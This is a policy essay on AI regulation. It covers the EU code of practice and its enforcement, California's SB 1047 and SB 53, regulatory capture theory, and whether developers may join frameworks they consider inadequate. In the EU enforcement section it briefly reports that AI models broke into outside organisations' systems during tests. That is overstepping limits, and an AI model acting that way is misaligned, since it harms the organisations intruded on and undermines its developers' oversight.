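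The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code, but comparing the counts is misleading because some of the drop was reorganisation. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks, which the final code includes in a broader commitment on who is responsible for safety.

The final code still requires outside evaluators to test the most advanced models, with two exceptions. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could excuse a company that didn't look very hard. Even so, the requirement is firmer than anything in most developers' own safety frameworks, which suggests that the drafters did more than write down what the industry already did.

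### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 companies, including Anthropic, as signatories to the full code and xAI as a partial signatory. TechInformed noted that the original list included no Chinese developers, and the later list included none either.

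xAI, the partial signatory, said in the statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* that it "supports AI safety". It objected to the rest of the code as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, justified Meta's refusal to sign the code by saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission says the code adds no obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones. Both may be partly right, because the Act's general wording leaves room for several ways of complying, and a company that signs gives up some of that freedom.

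### What the Commission offered signatories

The main benefit of signing is simpler supervision. The European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and to treat them as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement it fully. This leniency lasted until August 2026. Companies that didn't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. The Commission warned that they might also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

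Signing also gives a company some continuing influence. The Commission's AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code consistently. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and share any proposed update with the signatories, who can decide whether to sign the new version. They can also withdraw at any time, so a dissatisfied company can still threaten to leave.

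### What happened after August 2, 2026

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office's new enforcement powers escalate. The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, and finally require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also turn promises that a company offers during talks into legal obligations, which no White House accord allows.

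The European Commission (2026) said beforehand that it would still prefer informal talks with developers and would use its formal powers where talks were not enough. By July 31, it was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside systems, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). That exceeds the number of signatories, so the Commission must have written to some companies that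 had not signed. It did not name any of them. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

Close dialogue with the European Commission may have spared some developers a set of security questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and more detailed security questions went to selected developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers did not get the security questions because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them. But a company can have that dialogue without signing the code of practice, so this is not clearly a benefit of signing.

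Cooperation was not always enough, either. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

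### Did signing make a difference?

Four large developers have had similar incidents, which allows a rough comparison.

| Developer | Position on the code | Incident made public in 2026 | Known response from the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Signed in full | Claude entered outside organisations' systems during tests | Information request; investigation reportedly planned |
| **OpenAI** | Signed in full | Models broke into Hugging Face during tests | Information request; investigation reportedly planned |
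| **Google** | Signed in full | Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test | None specific to Google |
| **Meta** | Refused | A hacking incident involving its model | None specific to Meta |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that reportedly face an investigation, both signed the code, so signing did not protect them from scrutiny. Meta refused to sign and does not appear to face an investigation. This does not show that refusing protected Meta, because the Commission may have sent it confidential requests, and the incidents may have differed in seriousness.

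Google's case shows that something other than the code affects who faces an investigation. Like Anthropic, Google signed the code in full and one of its models entered real companies' systems, but no planned investigation of Google has been reported. Timing may partly explain this. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed its incident on September 18, more than three weeks after the first requests went out.

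The public would mostly be unable to see the difference in treatment that the Commission promised. The Commission said that companies outside the code might receive more requests, but it has not published how many each company gets. Christoph suggested in May that Meta would be the obvious test of whether the Commission treats signatories better, but there was no public result by early December. The AI Office does have a reason to keep the promise, because it is small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and signatories that report in a standard format save them time.

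Meta's refusal has not ended its contact with regulators either. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Meta said in July that it would develop tools for marking AI-generated content and work with the AI Office to keep the approach to compliance practical. Meta can therefore try to influence how officials apply one part of the Act while rejecting the code for another.

The reported investigations may also expose a gap in the Act that the code can't fill. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened while the companies were testing models. According to Stanciuc's article, the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers such research. Signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's development. However, the Commission has always said that the code does not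 go beyond the Act, so the Commission would struggle to use that promise to punish conduct the Act exempts.

### What Anthropic changed in California's first bill

The California case offers better evidence of influence, because one developer wrote down what it wanted and state senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, publicly responded. The bill, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024 and aimed to prevent critical harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to have a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down, and yearly outside audits.

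Anthropic sent Wiener a letter on July 23, offering to support the bill if he amended it. The company argued that safety practices for advanced AI were too new for the state to prescribe. It preferred to let developers write their own protocols and hold them liable if a catastrophe happened and their protocol had been inadequate. Wiener announced amendments on August 15.

| Provision | Before the amendments | After the amendments | Who had asked for the change |
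|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalties before any harm** | The attorney general could seek them for unsafe practices | Available only after harm, or if a threat to public safety was imminent | Anthropic |
| **Regulator** | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; a board within an existing agency | Anthropic |
| **Adapting someone else's model** | A small developer could become responsible for the adapted model | Responsible only after spending at least $10 million on adapting it | Open-source developers and startups |

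Wiener said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, but not all. An official's acknowledgement is much stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between two texts. But Wiener had a reason to publicize the company's help, because support from a leading developer made his bill look reasonable. The bill also had to pass the Assembly's appropriations committee, which reviews what bills cost the state. Dropping a proposed government division would have helped there whether or not Anthropic had asked for it.

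The limit on penalties weakened the bill in an important way. A fine after a catastrophe doesn't help the people already hurt, and a company might not be able to pay for the damage. The attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous activity, but it is difficult to prove danger before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic replied that officials might otherwise force companies to follow practices that turned out to be useless, and that the prospect of liability would make developers careful. That argument is reasonable for harms a company could survive and pay for, but less convincing for the disasters the bill was mainly about.

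Removing the division had a similar drawback, because a specialist office could have built up the technical knowledge to question a developer's safety protocol. The remaining board would still have issued guidance and updated the rules on which models the bill covered, so California would have kept some expertise and created less bureaucracy.

The $10 million threshold is easier to defend. It gave small developers a clear rule and left the original developer responsible for most adapted versions. But a dangerous modification might cost far less than $10 million, and its maker would not have the bill's duties.

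### The other developers and the veto

On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate advanced AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions.

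Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta was particularly worried that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be liable for what others did with them. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, said California should probably pass it.

The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He worried that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

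Anthropic therefore influenced the text of a bill that never became law, while the developers that opposed the bill got the result they wanted. Their letters don't prove they caused it. Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California had to leave the subject to Congress, and prominent politicians and investors had also urged him to veto the bill. He may have found the companies' economic warnings more persuasive than he admitted in his message, but that can't be determined from a public letter.

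Anthropic won most of the changes it asked for, but Newsom still vetoed the bill. The changes dealt with enforcement and liability, so they could not have resolved his stated objection that the bill covered models according to what they cost to train.

### How SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academic experts for advice. Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency, whistleblower protection and ways for outsiders to check companies' claims. In July Wiener expanded SB 53, a narrower bill than the vetoed one, to include duties based on that advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

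SB 53 is much closer to what Anthropic proposed in 2024, because it holds developers to safety frameworks they write themselves. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't include SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its liability rules. The $1 million fines that Stelling and colleagues describe are small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

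Anthropic may deserve only some of the credit for this design. The governor's experts had recommended transparency, several developers were already publishing frameworks, and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. Any of these could have led to much the same law without Anthropic's 2024 letter.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, after Wiener had settled most of the text. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that development of powerful AI would continue in the meantime. It also argued that a legal duty to publish would stop developers from cutting back on disclosure as competition increased. The late endorsement may have helped the bill pass, but it can't explain provisions already in the text.

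The July version of the bill required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but the final law does not. Supporters of audits could fairly call this the most serious weakening of the bill, because it left outsiders with fewer ways to check whether a company follows its framework. The argument against the requirement is that there were few qualified AI auditors and no agreed standards for their work, although the 2030 start date would have allowed more than four years to develop both. Industry groups had opposed the bill, but its successive versions don't show who got the audits removed.

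In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's AI code of practice. The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea, which is that California's emergency services office may let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, and Meta called it a positive step.

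The resemblance suggests that OpenAI's request had some effect, but other companies and trade groups also wanted to avoid duplicate state and federal rules. The more distinctive part of the request, that California accept a signature on the European code as proof of compliance, did not make it into the law.

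## When does influence become regulatory capture?

Developers benefited when California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53. Under one influential theory, that benefit would be a sign of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

Governments can force people to comply, so they can give an industry benefits that companies can't get on their own. Stigler listed four that industries seek: subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Industries often prefer limits on competitors to cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. US oil import quotas, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as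 much to the industry. Voters would reject such a scheme in a direct and informed vote, but they can't vote on every issue, so representatives make most decisions.

People now closely associate Stigler's article with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. In AI, his theory supports the suspicion that leading developers want licensing to keep smaller rivals out.

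### What a charge of capture has to prove

Stigler thought researchers should infer a policy's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation makes someone better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. A company can also benefit from an official's mistake, or from a rule that serves the public well.

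Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should:

- say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to show that the claim is wrong
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

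They accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false accusations are more common. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have treated the letter as proof of what the commission did, although it only shows what one lawyer expected.

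Few cases come close to passing the test. The best US candidate is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, according to Stigler, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss question the evidence that the airlines caused the board's decisions.

Some scholars distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation, so the remedy is to repair the rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely.

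This distinction matters for arguments against regulating AI at all. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and prefers to rely on general law, such as fraud and negligence law. Dickinson has other reasons, including the difficulty of predicting technology. But the risk of capture justifies doing without a law only if the capture would be strong.

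### Testing the EU's open-source exemption

One exemption in the EU's AI Act looks suspicious. Yew and Judge (2025) report in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google responded to an early draft in 2021 by asking legislators to make clear that the Act did not cover open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, because it was critically important to innovation. The final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

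There is good evidence that Google lobbied and that the law moved in the direction Google wanted, though not as far as it had asked. It is harder to say what the public interest required. If a developer's duties should depend only on how dangerous its system is, an exemption based on the licence is a mistake. But open release lets outside researchers study a system and small companies build on it, and the Act still covers high-risk uses. Anyone who finds those benefits more important could consider the exemption good policy, and therefore not capture, however hard Google lobbied.

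Causation is the step with the least proof. Yew and Judge compare Google's request with the final text, but they do not show that legislators acted because of the request. Legislators may have heard the same argument from others or thought of it themselves. Google's intent is also unproven, since the company gave a public-interest reason and may have believed it. Internal emails or meeting records could help settle both points.

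Stigler's method could easily mislead here. Google asked for the exemption before Meta had released any Llama model, but a researcher who looked only at who gained might conclude that legislators designed it for Meta. Meta may be among the largest beneficiaries, because it describes its Llama models as open-source, although others dispute the label.

### How companies reach policymakers

The usual routes of influence include lobbying, hiring officials and controlling information. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of possible routes and asked which mattered most in US AI policy. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at advocacy groups, foundations and think tanks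 in the United States and Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

| Route | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| **Advocacy** | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and other events | 13 |
| **Academic capture** | Fund research and form partnerships with universities | 10 |
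| **Information management** | Withhold information or release only what helps them | 9 |
| **Status** | Benefit from officials' respect for their expertise and fame | 7 |
| **Media capture** | Pay for content and build relationships with journalists | 7 |

These numbers show what the experts considered important, but don't measure how much each route changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and it left out the companies' side. Most experts did not think US AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about the amount of industry influence.

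Lobbying is the easiest route to measure. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In the same year, senior European Commission members held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

When officials move to companies, they take their contacts and knowledge with them. Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. In Washington, a top aide to Senate leader Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The aide's move may have been unrelated to the invitation. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, but several expected more of them once there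 were AI rules to interpret.

Companies also help pay for technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could mean that the companies' money buys weaker rules, or that people who understand the technology write more sensible ones.

Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook without anyone lobbying them. One expert said that some politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that company executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only people who build AI understand it. Auditors may also adopt the industry's outlook, because they attend the same events as the companies they assess. This is a particular concern under the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor.

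Stigler thought industries would often want regulation that kept competitors out. Most of the experts instead feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars, because few companies could afford to enter anyway.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and see the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. They analysed news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, similar to methods used by the tobacco, drug and oil industries (University of Edinburgh, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*). News reports are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but they rarely show that a particular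 rule would have been different without the attempt, so they leave the causation step of Carpenter and Moss's test unproven.

### When regulators depend on the industry's knowledge

Information capture happens when companies gain control over regulators' decisions through the information they supply. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner originally described it as well-resourced companies sending regulators more technical material than anyone else can. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised this problem. The more common worry in AI is that companies provide too little information. OpenAI, for example, published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. An agency that can't test a model itself has to rely on what the developer chooses to show it.

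Companies can also gain an advantage by keeping a debate technical. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared arguing with them to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A technical debate can shut out groups that have a stake in the decision but no engineers.

Critics see this dependence in government testing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites the testing agreements that the US government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 as a sign that the government was regulating AI "in lockstep with" the industry's experts. The agreements show that the government needed the companies' cooperation, but they also gave it access to models it would not otherwise have had, so they are weak evidence that policy moved away from the public interest.

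According to Yew and Judge, developers present safety evaluations as scientific enough to decide when their own voluntary safeguards should take effect, but say the science is too young when legislators propose binding rules. In 2024, Amodei wrote about California's SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also called risk evaluations "nascent" in 2023 and encouraged the government to help develop them. Developers pay for some of this research, and the results can make their voluntary frameworks look more rigorous. Yew and Judge argue that this draws attention away from legal requirements and toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

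The developers' two claims may be consistent. A company can correct a bad threshold in its own policy within weeks, while a legislature might take years to correct one in a law. In 2026 Anthropic admitted that its tests could not clearly show whether some risks were high, which supports what Amodei had said about the science. But the admission also suggests that the company's voluntary thresholds were no firmer than legal ones would have been.

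Yew and Judge show that an argument about immature science can serve a company's interests, but not that it changed a law. They don't claim that the companies' safety work is useless or insincere. SB 1047 is the best candidate for capture, because Senator Wiener said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Even so, anyone alleging capture would have to show that the earlier version served the public better. Amodei has since changed his position, and by November 2026 he wanted mandatory testing.

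### What companies put in writing

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and most agencies post the comments online. If companies were using these comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, researchers should be able to see it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) looked for this in 13,698 comments from 40 dockets on AI, which are public files for proposed rules or requests for information. Removing very short comments, mass mailings and some other material left 2,664 comments, of which 709 came from businesses. The study then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

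Businesses supplied less evidence than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites.

Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

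This is useful evidence against a simple version of the theory, but counting citations can miss what regulators most need from a developer. A company might report an unpublished test result and have no source to cite. A cited website could contain a detailed technical report or an advertisement, and Tran and colleagues did not examine what the websites said. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited more legal and government sources than businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may reach regulators through them.

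The study also can't show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to a final rule. In earlier research on other subjects, the first studies found little sign that businesses had unusual influence, but later studies with more data found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules.

An agency may discuss a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that this helps an agency defend its rule in court by showing that it considered the objections. A citation in the official record is therefore poor evidence that a company got what it wanted.

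Anyone can read and reply to a public comment, but outsiders may never learn what a company told an official in a private meeting. A company with good access to officials has little need to put its best arguments in the public record, so it might file a short comment with few sources and explain the details in person.

The study examined public comments, so its findings give no reassurance about the White House accord, which companies and officials drafted in private, or about the government's secret framework for reviewing models before release.

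### When the developer depends on the government

Governments can also influence companies. Stigler described the state as "a potential resource or threat to every industry". A developer that relies on government contracts, or needs officials' approval to release a model, may weaken its own safeguards or stop criticising the government.

Officials don't have to threaten anyone for this to happen. Suppose a developer has a government contract worth $1 billion and thinks that public criticism would add five percentage points to the risk of losing it. Criticism then has an expected cost of $50 million. A developer with no contract can make the same criticism for free. (These numbers are invented.)

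The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk gave other developers reason to think the consequences could be much worse. The injunction Anthropic won in March, discussed in LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, showed that courts can limit this kind of pressure, but it came about a month after Hegseth announced the designation.

Some evidence suggests that dependent developers yield to governments. Google reportedly promised to adjust its safety settings for the Pentagon, and companies offered the White House safety ideas to keep their federal contracts. But Google might have accepted the same terms from any large customer, and the companies' ideas may have been good. As with capture, showing that a developer yielded requires some evidence of what it would otherwise have done.

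Some developers have criticised the government and kept working with it, as OpenAI did over the limited release of GPT-5.6. But public criticism is a biased sample, because a company that keeps quiet leaves no statement to study. The emails between Anthropic and the Pentagon became public only because of a lawsuit, and similar evidence about other developers may exist but never come out.

The risk increases when the same officials handle several kinds of business with a company. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI for the Pentagon, is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. A developer that wants stricter audits may have to argue for them to someone who can affect its military contracts.

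An agency and a developer can also come to depend on each other. An agency that has built its work around a model may not want to hear that the model is unsafe, and the developer may not want to tell it. In private forums, such as the working group that OpenAI said the Pentagon planned, there may be nobody present with a reason to raise the problem.

### Learning from industry without being steered by it

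Companies hold much of the knowledge about AI, so regulators who refused to consult them would be poorly informed. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable, and desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

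Ignorance can also leave existing laws unenforced. One expert told Wei and colleagues that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and that technology companies had sometimes broken established rules for about ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening. This is also a problem for Dickinson's preference for general law, since courts and enforcers have to understand a technology before they can apply old rules to it.

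Public records of contacts between companies and officials would help with the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test. If officials published records of their meetings and the drafts companies sent them, outsiders could check who asked for a change and when. But most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would do much to reduce industry influence, and one expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly. Another said that two US disclosure laws, on lobbyists and on agents of foreign governments, work because the government enforces them strictly.

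Independent expertise would address the dependence more directly. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding NIST and giving academics access to computing power and data. An agency with its own engineers can check a developer's claims and consult researchers who don't need the developer's money. This would be expensive, and many people with the right skills would still come from the industry.

Limits on job moves pose a similar difficulty. Stricter rules on what officials may do after leaving government would make it harder for companies to reward them with jobs, but might also discourage experts from joining the government. Wei and colleagues suggest combining ethics rules with better pay and working conditions. They also suggest training ethics offices, because one expert said that conflict-of-interest reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries.

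Officials could also bring in other groups earlier. One expert thought the most important stage might be before anyone had drafted a law, when officials decide what problem it should solve. Officials could offer civil society groups the kind of special workshops that developers had with the drafters of the European code. But wider consultation takes time, and the technology may change before it ends.

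*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, instead of relying on a single regulator. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from some lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Competition between these bodies might produce better methods, but developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient body. The proposal includes safeguards to stop bodies from lowering their standards to attract developers. These would need to be strong, because private auditors, like government agencies, can come to depend on the companies they assess.

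## Is it wrong to join a framework one thinks inadequate?

A developer could calculate that joining a weak framework would do more good than harm and still think it wrong to join. A case published in 1973 by the British philosopher Bernard Williams illustrates this kind of conflict. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would go to someone with no such scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

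If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. His family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. If he declines, a rival is certain to take it and would do more harm. Williams notes in *Against Utilitarianism* that this answer is obvious to utilitarians, who hold that people should choose whatever produces the most well-being overall. He doubts that the answer is even correct.

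Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates Williams's objection into two parts, one about responsibility and one about integrity. Utilitarianism holds George responsible for what the other chemist does because George could have prevented it, whereas Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. Integrity here means the unity between a person's deepest commitments and their actions. If George drops his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences, he was never really committed to that opposition.

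Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, an army captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, but objected that utilitarianism made the decision look easy.

One common reply is that George is being squeamish, since he avoids taking part himself while the weapons improve faster. Williams answered that calling George squeamish adds no new fact to the case and only invites him to look at his feelings as a utilitarian would. In 2000, the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford made a better reply, arguing that any plausible morality will ask people to set their commitments aside in an emergency, and that real emergencies are common.

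A commitment can also be about outcomes. If George had devoted his life to reducing the harm from chemical weapons, he could take the job to slow the research and still keep his integrity. A developer founded to make AI safer is in roughly that position, so integrity doesn't automatically require it to refuse to join a framework it considers too weak.

### How a company differs from George

Williams thought George's choice was too private to set a precedent. But a developer's contract with the Pentagon makes the news, so the next supplier learns what the last one accepted. Williams also observed that people can mistakenly follow a precedent when their own situation is different. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" while keeping control of its safeguards. A supplier that accepted the same phrase without keeping that control would be misreading OpenAI's example, but OpenAI could have foreseen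 this and should count it as a reason against signing.

George also decides only for himself, while a chief executive decides for thousands of people who disagree with one another. The OpenAI and Google employees who backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit did so "in their personal capacities". They are closer to George than their companies are, because each can ask whether to keep working on the product. Other employees may feel just as strongly that they should help the armed forces, so whichever way a company decides, it can't claim to be protecting the integrity of its whole staff. It can, however, let individuals stay off a project.

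George's salary would relieve real hardship, and a utilitarian rightly counts that in favour of the job. A large developer has no comparable need, and the revenue gives it a motive to accept the older chemist's argument about who would take its place.

The older chemist has presumably accepted his own argument. If every reluctant chemist accepted it, the laboratory would have a full staff, many of them opposed to its work. One graduate's refusal could not change that. But only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, so one company's refusal is harder to dismiss as futile.

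### What makes a supplier complicit?

Williams's case leaves open how much blame George would bear for the weapons if he took the job. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) offers a way to judge people who help with someone else's wrongdoing. Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin, a philosopher, draw heavily on dilemmas in humanitarian work. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that another person commits. A gang member who keeps lookout during a robbery is more than complicit, because he is one of the robbers.

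*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their account as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers what the helper knew and whether it acted freely. As an invented example, suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and a fully responsible developer makes a contribution of 0.25 to a wrong with a badness of 0.8. If the developer does not share the wrongdoer's purpose, its blame is 0.2. If threats halve its responsibility, its blame falls to 0.1. A helper bears no blame if it has no responsibility, but it can still bear a lot if it merely dislikes the wrong.

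Now take a developer that has publicly called a framework's terms unsafe and signs them anyway.

**Badness** is how wrong the act itself is, whatever the official's motives. Mass surveillance of citizens would be a grave wrong, and so would fielding a weapon that kills civilians because its model is unreliable. Until a government does something of this kind, the developer has taken a risk but has not helped with a wrong. It is hard even to name a wrong that the White House accord could lead to. The worst plausible result is that superficial audits reassure people who ought to be worried, which is much less serious than what a military contract could lead to.

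**Contribution.** Lepora and Goodin ask whether the wrong depended on the help, how close the help came to the final act, and whether the helper could reverse it. A backup assassin counts as "potentially essential" because the first assassin might have missed. Being replaceable therefore reduces a supplier's share of the blame but doesn't remove it. In February 2026, Claude was the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so whoever replaced it would contribute a great deal. By May, eight companies had agreements, so each company's contribution mattered less. A model that proposes targets is also closer to a killing than one that translates manuals. OpenAI can end its future help by switching off its cloud service, but nobody can undo a search that has already exposed someone.

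**Knowledge.** A developer that has called the terms unsafe can't plead ignorance. Keeping its doubts private wouldn't excuse it either, because Lepora and Goodin also count what a helper could and should have known, and a company that builds a model should understand its failings better than almost anyone. Secrecy is also a poor excuse, because a company that supplies a model for a classified system knows before signing that it won't be able to see how the model is used.

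A supplier's blame depends partly on how free it was to refuse. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame for it. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic were severe, but Anthropic still refused, so other suppliers probably had a real choice. Such threats reduce a supplier's blame and add to the government's. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, a man forces another to commit murder by threatening the other man's wife, and they blame the man who made the threat more than the killer.

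**Shared purpose.** OpenAI lists mass domestic surveillance among its red lines, so it would bear less blame for such surveillance than a supplier that wanted it to happen. Wanting to help defend the country doesn't count against a supplier either. But objecting in public affects only this second half of the formula, so a developer can sincerely oppose a use of its model and still bear much of the blame for making it possible.

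This does not mean that the developer must refuse. Hugo Slim's review of Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* quotes the book's conclusion that contributing to a wrong "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". Oskar Schindler, for example, helped the Nazi war effort and used his position to save Jews from the Holocaust. But Lepora and Goodin insist that a lesser evil is still an evil, and that anyone who contributes to one "has a case to answer". For a developer, this means justifying its decision openly before the company depends on the contract. Slim expects some readers to find the book's position too permissive, particularly those who think that certain regimes or industries deserve no help.

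### Are there compromises nobody may make?

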